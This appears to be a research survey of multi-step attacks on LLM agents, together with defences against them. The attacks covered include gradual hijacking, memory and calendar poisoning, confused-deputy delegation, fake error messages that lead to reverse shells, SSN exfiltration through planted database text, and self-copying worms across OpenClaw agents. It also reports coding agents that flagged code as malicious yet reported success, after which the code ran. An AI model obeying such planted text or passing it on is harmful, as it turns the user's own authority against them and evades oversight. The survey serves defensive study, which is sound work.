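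The steps in these attacks are not always as harmless as the theory requires. In a published example of tool chaining, the user pastes bomb-making instructions into a holiday itinerary under a harmless description. A filter that scanned the pasted text could stop the attack at that step, so some of these attacks succeed because the agent checks content poorly, not because the harm is invisible at each step.

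Jiang and colleagues compared long attacks with one-shot attacks only for task injection, using AgentDojo's standard planted message as the one-shot version. The success rate against GPT-5.1 rose from 2.1% with the standard message to 21.5% with the long attack, and against GPT-4o it rose from 62.5% to 79.9%. The rate hardly changed against Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% to 43.1%) and stayed at zero against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

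This comparison changes both the attack's length and whether it adapts, because the standard message is a fixed text while the long attack adapts to the agent's behaviour. In separate tests on GPT-4o and Qwen 3, allowing more turns raised success more steeply than allowing more rounds of rewriting. That suggests length has an effect of its own, though a one-shot attack that adapted equally well would be a better baseline.

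### How single-turn defences fared

The team then added defences designed for single messages. Against a hostile user, they tried a safety reminder in the system prompt and Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for harmful messages. Against planted text, they tried repeating the user's request at every step and checking each tool result with a DeBERTa classifier, a small language model trained to spot injected instructions. These are the attack success rates against GPT-5.1, in percent.

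| Attack | No defence | Reminder or repeated request | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 59.8 | 20.7 | 55.4 |
| Tool chaining | 94.6 | 75.7 | 48.6 |
| Objective drifting | 73.7 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
| Task injection | 21.5 | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Memory poisoning | 51.3 | 27.0 | 38.5 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. Their results support this when the user is hostile, since Llama Guard barely reduced intent hijacking. But the DeBERTa classifier stopped most task injection and objective drifting on GPT-5.1, and it cut task injection on Qwen 3 from 93.1% to 6.9%. Many of the planted fragments must have been recognisable on their own.

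AgentLAB's figures don't include how many harmless tasks these defences disrupted. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this disruption for a similar classifier on three other models. The classifier reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed from 62–87% to 24–30%. Few operators would accept such a drop, so AgentLAB's low attack rates overstate what single-turn detection can achieve in practice.

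*ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on newer models than those in AgentLAB, using simulated tasks that mostly needed five or more tool calls. The attacker sends a single plausible request and controls the descriptions and results of some of the agent's tools, using them to steer the agent back whenever it leaves the planned path. Even when a language model monitored for attacks, they succeeded 62.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 60.0% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.5% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

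The study is useful here because the harm builds up over many steps, although the attack doesn't rely on persuasion over many messages. The attacker also has unusual power as both the user and a tool supplier. Screening the opening request left the attack success rate at 85.8%, while a monitor that read the agent's accumulated actions lowered it to 43.3%. SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, lowered it to 0.8%, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it may also have made the agent worse at finishing long tasks.

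### Agent design and Microsoft's tests

The software around the model also affects how far a gradual attack gets. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues ran eight agent designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and gave them research questions to answer over several turns. They introduced 14 kinds of attack gradually within one conversation, without resetting the agent. They counted a security break when the agent's records showed, for example, an unauthorised tool call, an action taken on the wrong person's authority, or a changed objective.

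The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph, which uses a structured control flow, to 51% for AutoGPT. Designs with more tools, more retries, or weaker separation between planning, memory and tool permissions tended to do worse. Stopping two of the agents from writing to persistent memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

An operator can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, but the ranking is only a rough guide. Each design's average covers only the attacks that apply to it, so the averages are not all based on the same attacks. They also include attacks that run up the operator's bill, which don't necessarily change the agent's goal. The study didn't test single-turn versions of the same attacks, so we can't tell how much the long conversation added. Its labels for individual attack types conflict with some of its reported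 rates, so the averages for each design are more reliable than the figures for each attack type.

Microsoft's red team spent a year attacking deployed agent products. It reports that incremental escalation and session context contamination (planting biasing data early in a session) were highly effective and difficult to detect. Neither the planted data nor any single step of an escalation looks clearly abnormal, so a defender has to analyse behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems could not do.

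Escalation also got past human approval, because in some chains no single action clearly needed a person's review even though the combined result did. Microsoft recommends tracking where each item in the context came from, limiting how much outside content can influence a session, and watching for unusual build-up. Its report supports the claim that these attacks work on real products, but it gives no counts or success rates from which to estimate how often they work.

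### Scoring a session instead of a message

A small calculation shows why session-level detection helps and why it is difficult. Suppose a hostile user sends the office assistant five messages. A filter gives each one a 0.2 chance of being part of an attack and blocks at 0.5, so all five pass. A session-level monitor could instead treat the scores as independent pieces of evidence and calculate the chance that at least one message belongs to an attack:

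1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ).

For the five messages, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, which is above the threshold. The total already reaches 0.59 at the fourth message, so the monitor could intervene before the fifth.

An innocent employee who works with the assistant all day might send 50 messages that score 0.02 each. The same rule would give this session a score of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64, and would block the employee at message 35. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would separate these two sessions, but an innocent session of 60 such messages would score 0.70, higher than the attack.

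The rule fails because it counts every low score as a little evidence of an attack, when a score of 0.02 is mostly evidence that the message is ordinary. The errors also aren't independent, because a filter that gives slightly raised scores to an accountant's vocabulary will probably do so whenever that vocabulary appears.

Averaging the scores avoids the problem with long sessions, since the attack averages 0.2 and the innocent session 0.02. But as Corll points out, an average can never exceed the highest single score, so the attack would never reach 0.5. An operator could lower the threshold to 0.1, but an attacker could then hide hostile messages among harmless ones.

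Corll proposes a compromise that needs no language model:

score = peak + 0.45m + 0.15(c − 1) + bonuses, up to a maximum of 1.

Peak is the highest score of any message, m is the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern, and c is the number of different kinds of pattern. The bonuses apply when scores keep rising or when the user repeatedly sends nearly the same message. Because m is a share and not a count, a session doesn't become more suspicious just by getting longer. If every message in the example matched one kind of pattern and no bonus applied, the attack would score 0.65 and the innocent session 0.47. A threshold of 0.6 would separate them, but Corll's setting of 0.7 would let both through.

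In a test on 10,654 conversations, Corll's method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, those rates would produce about 13 false alarms for every attack caught. Corll built nearly all the attacks by combining sentences from a collection of known jailbreaks, which favors a detector that searches for known phrases. The method caught none of the conversations in a separate Crescendo-style set. Their messages contained no suspicious phrases, so each message scored zero and the combined score was also zero.

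To catch those attacks, a detector has to follow the meaning of the conversation. Mishra and colleagues track how far the conversation has drifted from the user's first stated purpose, how much sensitive information the answers have revealed in total, and whether the model is refusing less often. A simple weighted sum of these signals did little better than chance on their harder test set (AUROC of about 0.60). A small model trained on the same kind of signals reached 0.92 on attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier that reads the full conversation, reached 0.997 on those attacks, so these signals may be unnecessary when a capable model can read the whole conversation.

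Session length can also distort the tests. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a public set of 1,800 sessions, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison session had one. A program that only counted messages would get a perfect score on CoSafe, but in real use it would flag anyone with a long task. Mishra and colleagues therefore use sessions of equal length in their own test sets.

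### Shadow memory

Reading the full history before every action is expensive, and early warning signs can get lost in it. The defence built by Wang and colleagues, ShadowMem, keeps a separate set of security notes instead. Before each tool call, a memory manager updates the notes from the latest step:

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1}),

where m is the notes and s is the most recent action, result and user message. A judge then reads the notes and the proposed action, and either approves the action or blocks it with a reason. A single small model does both jobs. The team trained it by rewarding correct decisions, and it gives the notes credit for helping with later decisions as well as the current one.

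They tested it first against a hostile user who chained tool calls on an agent running GPT-5.1. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. A trained judge that read the raw history did worse on both measures (16.7% and 77.8%) and used nearly twice as many tokens. But the test was small. The percentages match 2 successful attacks out of 24 and 17 completed harmless tasks out of 18, and with 24 attacks the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%.

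Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem's security notes against planted tool results, using AgentLAB's task injection on three models that are relatively easy to hijack. The attack's success rate fell from between 93% and 98% to zero, and the agents completed almost as many harmless tasks as before. IPIGuard, which passes tool results through another language model, also kept the success rate below 4%, but on two of the three models it caused agents to complete fewer harmless tasks than ShadowMem did. The team trained and tested ShadowMem on the same kinds of attack and left out objective drifting and memory poisoning, so its performance against those two is unknown.

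The evaluation also included adaptive attackers. Planted text never succeeded, even when the attacker could read the security notes and the judge's reasons for each refusal. A hostile user who knew the design and tried to corrupt both the notes and the judge succeeded 12.5% of the time. That rate rose to 25% when a strong coding agent rewrote the attack after reading the notes and the judge's reasons.

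In one of those successes, the user wanted the agent to delete a confidential strategy document. The opening message called the file an outdated export and gave an innocent explanation for every detail the notes would later record, including the file's confidential label and the colleagues who still had access. The memory manager wrote down the explanations, and the judge approved the deletion.

When an attacker plants text, the honest user's request stays in the notes, and any action that departs from it stands out. Here the user supplied the false story, and nothing in the session contradicted it. To catch the lie, a monitor would have to check the story against a source the user can't write to, such as the company's record of which documents it has replaced.

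## Scheduled prompts and other recurring triggers

Closing a conversation usually ends a gradual attack, because the next session starts with a new context. To continue, the attacker needs something that brings the planted text back, such as a recurring invitation in a calendar that the office assistant reads every morning. Suppose a stranger sends an invitation whose description says that one supplier's requests are urgent. Each time the assistant reads the description, it gives that supplier slightly more of the employee's time, and its rules allow every meeting it books.

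### A scenario without a reported incident

Bhavsar and colleagues describe "goal-lock drift via scheduled prompts", in which a recurring trigger, such as a malicious invitation or a cron job (a task a computer runs at set times), "subtly reweights the agent's priorities over time" without breaking any declared policy. They give no incident or test result for it.

OWASP's announcement of its top ten doesn't include a real incident of goal-lock drift either. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak there as the real case of agent goal hijack and don't mention drift from a schedule. Shah's summary of OWASP mentions calendar invites but cites no incident involving them. Goal-lock drift is therefore best treated as a hypothetical attack rather than a documented one. The Gemini calendar study showed that an invitation can redirect an assistant, but through distinct actions such as deleting an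 event, not a slow shift in priorities.

The scenario also doesn't explain why the bias would grow. If an agent starts afresh each morning and reads the same sentence, the sentence should bias it by roughly the same amount each time. The bias could grow if the agent saved its revised priorities or read yesterday's plan before writing today's, or if the attacker kept editing the invitation. Otherwise, the employee would get a steady bias, which can still do harm.

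### How a redirection survives the end of a session

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In one, the planted text stays in an outside source, such as an email or document, and returns when the application retrieves it. In the other, the text is stored in the assistant's long-term memory, which the software adds to every conversation. A schedule deserves separate treatment because it controls when the agent reads the text and has to be removed in a different way.

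| What keeps the redirection alive | When the text returns | What removes it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schedule | At each set time | Deleting the scheduled task or the whole series of events | Deleting one day's event |
| A memory | In every new session | Deleting the saved entry | Deleting the email or page it came from |
| A source the agent retrieves again | When a task or question matches it | Deleting the source and any copy in the search index | Clearing the agent's memory |

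One attack can use all three. If the repeating invitation also gets the assistant to save a preference for the supplier, deleting the invitation leaves the preference in place, and if the employee deletes only the preference, the assistant may save it again the next morning. The employee has to delete the invitation, then the saved preference, and then check what the assistant has already booked.

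Retrieval is the least reliable of the three for an attacker. If a planted document had a 10% chance of matching the assistant's work on any given day, the assistant would read it about three times in 30 days, compared with 30 times for a daily event. But the attacker can wait. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* notes that planted text can sit in an inbox for weeks before a search retrieves it, while many security tools look for immediate malicious activity.

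Published attacks give much more evidence about memory and retrieval than about schedules. In their table of 36 studies and incidents, Brodt and colleagues mark nine as persisting through retrieval and six as persisting without it. The table has no category for persistence through a schedule.

### Poisoned memory in tests and in real use

The closest demonstrations to goal-lock drift involve memory. In October 2024, a researcher stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first case in which an attacker could keep directing an assistant through prompts alone. The attacker could change the goal at any time without planting anything new in memory, which is one way a bias could grow from day to day.

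Microsoft's red team often saw memory poisoning in its year of attacks on deployed agents, frequently combined with injection through outside content. One successful injection was enough because the agent carried the instruction into later sessions. Microsoft doesn't give a success rate, so AgentLAB's memory-poisoning tests remain the best measurement, though newer models may do better. Constantin includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

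Companies have also tried to plant memories in their website visitors' AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Any website can add the buttons with free software.

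If the assistant obeys the instruction, the company has hijacked its goal. Because the visitor clicks the button, the instruction carries the visitor's authority, as text from an email does when a user pastes it in.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. But Microsoft found the prompts in links sent by email, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

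Users can undo this kind of poisoning if they think to look. Most assistants have a settings page where users can review saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. A company can also search its email for links that open an AI assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt. Both checks are more likely to catch a blunt advertisement than a false preference that sounds like something the user might have said.

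### Agents that start work on their own

A proactive personal agent is more exposed to hijacking because it acts without waiting for its user to ask. Mayva's *The morning brief* describes a typical product. At 06:00 each day, the agent reads the user's sleep data, calendar, active goals, saved preferences and the outcomes of the previous day's tasks, then writes a plan for the day.

Text from the calendar, which a stranger may be able to write to, enters the same context as the user's goals. That context also includes yesterday's outcomes, so a plan skewed by an attacker could influence the next one. But Mayva takes only the number of unread messages from the inbox. This is a good way to use a channel without opening it to injection, because a sender can raise the number but can't put a sentence into the briefing.

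A daily schedule also gives the attacker more attempts for no extra work. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for injections in outside content is 0.21%. At that rate, an invitation that the agent read every day for a year would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, if each reading were an independent attempt. The true figure is probably much lower, because text that fails once will tend to fail again. But the agent may run while its user is asleep, so nobody is watching when an attempt succeeds.

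Many agents also read a standing instruction file at the start of each session. Mayva keeps goals, preferences and prohibitions in such files. If an attacker got an agent to edit one, the agent would treat the edit as the user's wishes in the next session. Adversa AI describes a related flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that became public in August 2025. Hidden text in a project's introductory file led the agent to change its settings so that it stopped asking for confirmation and could then run the attacker's commands. This changed the agent's permissions, not its goal, but an agent that can rewrite its settings can probably rewrite its instructions too.

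The obvious remedy is to store the file where the agent can't write to it. Velida does this for a personal health-data assistant by loading its system prompt from a configuration service at startup. Messages and tool results can't change the stored prompt, and an audit log records any change an administrator makes. This protects the standing instructions but not memories or calendar entries, which have to stay editable.

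OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, shows how much access attackers may have. Microsoft reports that an audit soon after OpenClaw's launch in January 2026 found 512 vulnerabilities. In the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking credentials, and the add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. These figures don't measure how often anyone planted a scheduled task or edited an instruction file, so the risk from those two methods is inferred from the access attackers had. There is even less evidence for slow drift in an always-on agent.

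### Comparing with a fixed baseline

Since each action in goal-lock drift is allowed, a defender has to look for a trend. An agent doesn't store its priorities as numbers, so the monitor must measure something that appears in the agent's logs. Suppose the office assistant normally gives suppliers 100 minutes of the employee's day, and the planted text raises this by 2% a day.

| Day | Minutes for suppliers | Change from the day before | Change from the original 100 |
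|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 2% | 6.1% |
| 30 | 181.1 | 2% | 81.1% |

A detector that compares each day with the last and raises an alarm at 5% never goes off, although the total rises by 81% in 30 days. With the same threshold, a detector that compares each day with the original level goes off on day three. In general, for daily growth r and a threshold θ, the alarm comes on the first whole day after

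ln(1 + θ) / ln(1 + r),

which is 2.46 here.

A fixed baseline limits the drift but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker who stops at 4.9% never sets off the alarm. Real schedules also vary, and if ordinary variation had a standard deviation of 4%, the detector would raise about three false alarms in an innocent month. Averaging over seven days would nearly eliminate them, but the detector would catch the attack on day six instead of day three. The delay seems acceptable when the harm builds up slowly.

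In the passage that Velida quotes, OWASP recommends a baseline that covers "goal state, tool-use patterns, and invariant properties", with alerts to operators when an agent deviates from it. OWASP doesn't specify there whether the baseline should stay fixed or move with recent behaviour, and that choice determines whether the alerts catch slow drift. Velida suggests an alert when an agent that usually makes one to three tool calls per turn makes ten or more. This would catch a sudden burst, but the assistant in the example could book its extra meetings without triggering it. Bhavsar and colleagues mention a large bank that is building a system to detect drift from a baseline, but they don't name the bank or report results.

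An alarm also can't distinguish an attack from unprompted drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studies this drift in coding agents whose instructions conflict with values they learned in training.

Another approach is to keep the goal from changing. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, includes a defence confusingly named Goal-Lock. It freezes the user's goal after an initial clarification, passes it to the model in a separate field and presents all on-screen text as untrusted evidence. If the two conflict, the goal takes precedence. In the published example, an agent booking a flight from Paris to Malmö closes a pop-up containing instructions to stop and contact customer service, then continues with the booking.

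This lock suits a task with a clear end, such as booking a flight. "Plan my day" is harder to protect because it doesn't rank one meeting above another. A note that marks a supplier as urgent doesn't conflict with that goal, so the assistant can follow both. For the lock to be useful here, the employee would also have to state priorities, such as a limit on time for suppliers.

### When the user's goals really change

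The main objection to a fixed baseline is that people's priorities change. If the employee takes over purchasing in March, the assistant should give suppliers more time. A detector that still uses February's figure will then raise an alarm every day until someone switches it off.

Letting the baseline update itself would reopen the gap. Suppose it resets to the current level every week. An attacker who slows the growth to 0.6% a day stays under the 5% alarm, because the weekly rise is only 4.3%. The total increase still reaches about 20% after 30 days and keeps growing.

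The baseline therefore needs updates approved by someone with authority. Velida quotes an OWASP rule that changes to an agent's goals must go through configuration management and human approval. That is practical for a company's standing instructions, which change rarely, but a personal assistant learns small preferences all the time, and few people would approve each one. A workable compromise might be to let the assistant learn freely until the total change passes the threshold, and only then ask its user. The request has to reach the user outside the agent's ordinary inputs, or an attacker could plant the approval too. According to Shah's summary, OWASP also recommends recording where each memory came from and letting suspicious ones expire, which would help the user see that a "preference" began as a stranger's invitation.

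The request should show the change from the level the employee originally chose, as well as the change since the last approval. In the 2% example, if each approval resets the baseline, the assistant asks every third day whether a rise of about 6% is all right. An employee who agrees each time will have approved the whole 81% rise after ten requests.

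## Spread from one agent to another

A hijacked agent that works alone can only use its own tools. Many companies now divide work among several agents, each with its own tools and permissions. In such a system, a hijacked agent can pass the attacker's goal to agents that never read the attacker's text.

### Delegation and the confused deputy

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to arrange next week's trip to a supplier. The assistant acts as the orchestrator, dividing the task among other agents. It asks a mail agent to find the supplier's messages, reads its report, and tells a booking agent to reserve a train and a hotel. The mail agent can read the inbox but can't spend money, while the booking agent has a company card but no access to the inbox.

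The agents exchange assignments and results as ordinary text. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this design, in which only the orchestrator has information about all the agents. A hijacked agent therefore has no information about which others it could use, but its report can still include an instruction to the orchestrator, as in the attacks on Google's assistants.

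Now suppose a stranger emails an instruction to book and prepay a room for a second traveller. The mail agent lists this in its report as an unfinished task, and the orchestrator assigns it.

| Who reads the request | Where it seems to come from | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | A stranger's email | Read the inbox |
| Orchestrator | The mail agent's report | Assign tasks to any agent |
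| Booking agent | The orchestrator's assignment | Pay with the company card |

Each agent that receives the request has a better reason to comply than the one before it. The booking agent might well ignore a stranger's email, but its job is to carry out the orchestrator's assignments. It also can't tell that the request began with a stranger, because the assignment doesn't mention the email.

In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem: someone tricks a program into using its authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. For example, a stranger who can't charge the company card could trick the booking agent into charging it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy and apply it to groups of AI agents. They argue that the agents in effect launder an attacker's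 request, so that it reaches the rest of the system as the output of a trusted agent.

### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues built an attack on a system's control flow, meaning the order in which it calls its agents. Agents send each other data, such as the contents of a file, and also metadata, such as progress reports and error messages. The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent to call next, so false metadata can change that decision. In the simplest version:

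1. The user asks the system to show the contents of a file, which an attacker wrote.
2. The orchestrator assigns the job to an agent that reads files.
3. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the only way to view the file is to run it as a program. The file agent passes this on as its result.
4. The orchestrator looks for another way to satisfy the user and tells a code-running agent to run the file.
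5. The program opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The attack exploits the system's ability to recover from errors. A system that gave up at every error message would resist the attack but fail at a lot of ordinary work.

The team tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. AutoGen offers several ways to choose the next agent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector uses one without that record, and round robin calls the agents in a fixed order. In the main test, a web page was designed to make the system download a harmful file and then run it. The team used three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the harmful code ran.

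| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |

The paper's headline range is 45% to 64%, averaged across models. But the three AutoGen rows average 67%, 70% and 77%, which are exactly the averages the paper lists for a different test, where the harmful file was already on the user's computer. The paper seems to have swapped the two sets of averages, so its headline range is probably too low for the web attack on AutoGen.

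Other forms of the attack worked less reliably. When a single web page held both the fake error and the harmful program, success on AutoGen ranged from 0% to 37%. A screenshot of the attack page, with no readable text behind it, succeeded between 0% and 65% of the time. The system occasionally opened a reverse shell after transcribing a video in which the researchers read the attack aloud.

Stealing data was harder than taking control of the computer, probably because it takes more steps. With GPT-4o in every role on Crew AI, a web page got the system to send out the user's personal details 27% of the time and to open a reverse shell 62% of the time.

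Three older injection templates, in contrast, got the systems to run harmful code at most 1% of the time. Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different threat from indirect prompt injection. The distinction is partly a matter of naming, because the attacker still plants text in something an agent reads. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) says the attack can be seen as a variant of prompt injection. But the test results do show that a system can resist familiar planted commands and still act on a plausible error message.

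### Why refusals did not stop the attack

The models often refused dangerous requests that a user made openly. When Triedman and colleagues directly asked the systems to open a reverse shell, those running GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never opened one. Systems running GPT-4o mini refused 86% of the time and complied 6% of the time, yet in one AutoGen setup that model ran the same kind of code in every web attack.

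The difference makes sense given what each agent sees. The file agent only reports an error. The orchestrator sees an obstacle and a suggested way around it. The code-running agent is told to run a file, which is a normal part of its work. None of them is openly asked to give a stranger control of the computer, so training a model to refuse that request doesn't help much.

Even when an agent noticed the danger, its warning did not always stop the others. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent added comments warning that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then gave the order to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file agent then wrote one and added a comment not to execute it, but another agent executed it.

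A refusal protects the user only if the rest of the system treats it as a reason to stop. These orchestrators could instead treat it as a failed step and try something else. The paper describes individual runs where this happened but doesn't report how often it did.

### Tests on later models

In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit. It published working demonstrations but no success rates. In one demonstration, the code-running agent could create web pages that the browsing agent later read, so an instruction in one agent's output could become part of another's input. The system ended up with a saved preference to run any code it found on a page.

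In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a document with hidden instructions to install malware, written in tiny white text on a white background. When a single agent read the document and had access to a command line, 15 of the 18 models ran the malware. When the team split the work between one agent that read documents and another that ran commands, all 18 models ran it, including the three that had resisted before.

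That 100% is the share of models that were vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Each model received six versions of the prompt, up to three times each, and counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that ran the malware in 15% of independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of counting as vulnerable within 18 attempts.

Lupinacci and colleagues say that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the command-running agent may have complied because its only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. It might also have run the same bare command if a person had sent it, which the experiment didn't test.

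Naik and colleagues tested a system in which an orchestrator controlled a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. As a safeguard, the database agent could open the private table only when the user had permission, so an attacker without permission could not get the numbers by asking for them.

Instead, the attacker planted an instruction in the public table, in a field for department names. Later, an employee with access to the private numbers asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers, and told the orchestrator to send them to the attacker's address. The orchestrator passed the request to the email agent, which sent the numbers. Every agent stayed within its permissions because it was using the employee's.

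The team ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models, using three database sizes and attackers who did or did not know the database's structure. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

In a system that mixed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, the attack's success depended mostly on which model read the planted text first. Claude Sonnet 4's resistance did not carry over when Claude was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents. The numbers leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase of the planted instruction hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never saw the suspicious wording. With the roles reversed, the attack failed completely in four of six tests and worked at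 most once in 84 queries in the other two.

Naik and colleagues also compared a database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. The attacker wanted the agent to copy the private data into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so alone, but under an orchestrator it did so once in every 78 to 500 queries. GPT-4.1 also became easier to attack, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder. Adding agents doesn't always increase the risk, but testing an agent alone doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in a group.

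*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,356 test cases to measure whether an attacker who already controls one agent's inputs, role description or messages can redirect the rest of the system. On coding tasks with GPT-4o mini, the final output served the attacker's goal every time in two of six systems, 48% of the time in AgentVerse and 20% of the time in CAMEL. CAMEL's result is less impressive than it looks, because it solved only 14% of coding tasks without an attack.

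A detector trained to spot injected text did not help on AutoGen, where the attack succeeded 93% of the time without it and 96% with it. An and colleagues explain that a message from a hijacked agent often looks like a normal one. After each step, their own defence deletes anything in an agent's state that the task doesn't need. This reduced the success rate of hijacking on AutoGen to 8%, but attacks that only tried to spoil the work still succeeded 83% of the time.

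Newer models have since replaced all the models used in these tests. Recent models resist planted text much better, so fewer of these chains should start. The studies don't measure how readily recent models obey a request from another agent.

### Injections that copy themselves

Each attack above redirects one system and ends once the harm is done. An attacker can also plant text that tells an agent to copy that text into whatever it sends, so that each agent that obeys becomes a new source of the attack. Brodt and colleagues distinguish spread between agents and applications on one device from spread to other people's devices, and self-copying text can spread either way.

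In 2024, researchers demonstrated attacks that spread from one AI agent to another. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, spread among AI email assistants in a simulated company and extracted confidential data. Its success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old emails. Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection spread among agents working together. According to Triedman and colleagues, it got systems running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

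In another early experiment, an altered image spread from one agent to more than a million others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, because the hijacked agent passes the attack on in its normal messages.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-copying attacks on an isolated network of unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the open-source framework for personal agents. An infected agent tried to persuade another agent in a shared chat to save new steps in its own standing instruction file. If it succeeded, the steps ran in every session and told the second agent to pass them on.

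The infected agent could point its target to a web page, recommend a malicious add-on, or send the new instructions directly. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the instructions, ran the harmful command after a restart, and passed the attack on. The table shows the results of 2,250 trials as percentages.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
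| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |

The infected agent could make three attempts, each with up to eight messages. The extra attempts raised the success rate against some models. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after three.

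The team also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The attack succeeded at 96% of hops through add-ons, 86% through web pages and 74% through direct messages. If those rates stayed constant, it would complete all five hops 82% of the time through add-ons (0.96⁵) but only 22% of the time through direct messages (0.74⁵). An add-on or a web page stays the same however many agents share it, but each agent has to write out a direct message again. The wording of the direct messages weakened from one agent to the next, for example from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion.

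When Zhang and colleagues blocked the agents from running harmful commands, the planted instructions still spread. None of the commands ran, but agents saved the instructions in 75% of trials (down from 79%) and passed them on in 70% (down from 76%). An operator who looked only for damage would have found nothing wrong. Running the tools in a sandbox, where file changes disappear when the session ends, stopped both the commands and the spread. The team examined the public configuration files of 14 active deployments, and none used the sandbox.

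### When an attack grows and when it dies out

Whether a self-copying attack can keep spreading depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent contacts, k, and the chance that each contact succeeds, p. Their product,

R = k × p,

is the average number of new cases that each case creates. Epidemiologists call it the reproduction number.

Suppose each hijacked agent contacts four others. If each contact succeeds with probability 0.3, each hijacked agent hijacks 1.2 others on average (R = 1.2), and the attack can grow. Starting from one agent, the expected total after ten rounds is about 32 hijacked agents. If the probability is 0.2, R is 0.8 and the attack dies out, and the expected total never exceeds five agents. With four contacts per agent, the attack can grow only if the success rate is above 25%.

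An attack can die out even when R is above 1. If the chance of spreading to each contact is 0.3, the first agent has a 24% chance of spreading the attack to none of its four contacts (0.7⁴), and later rounds can fail in the same way. About 60% of attacks that start from a single agent would die out by chance, and the rest would keep growing until they ran short of new agents.

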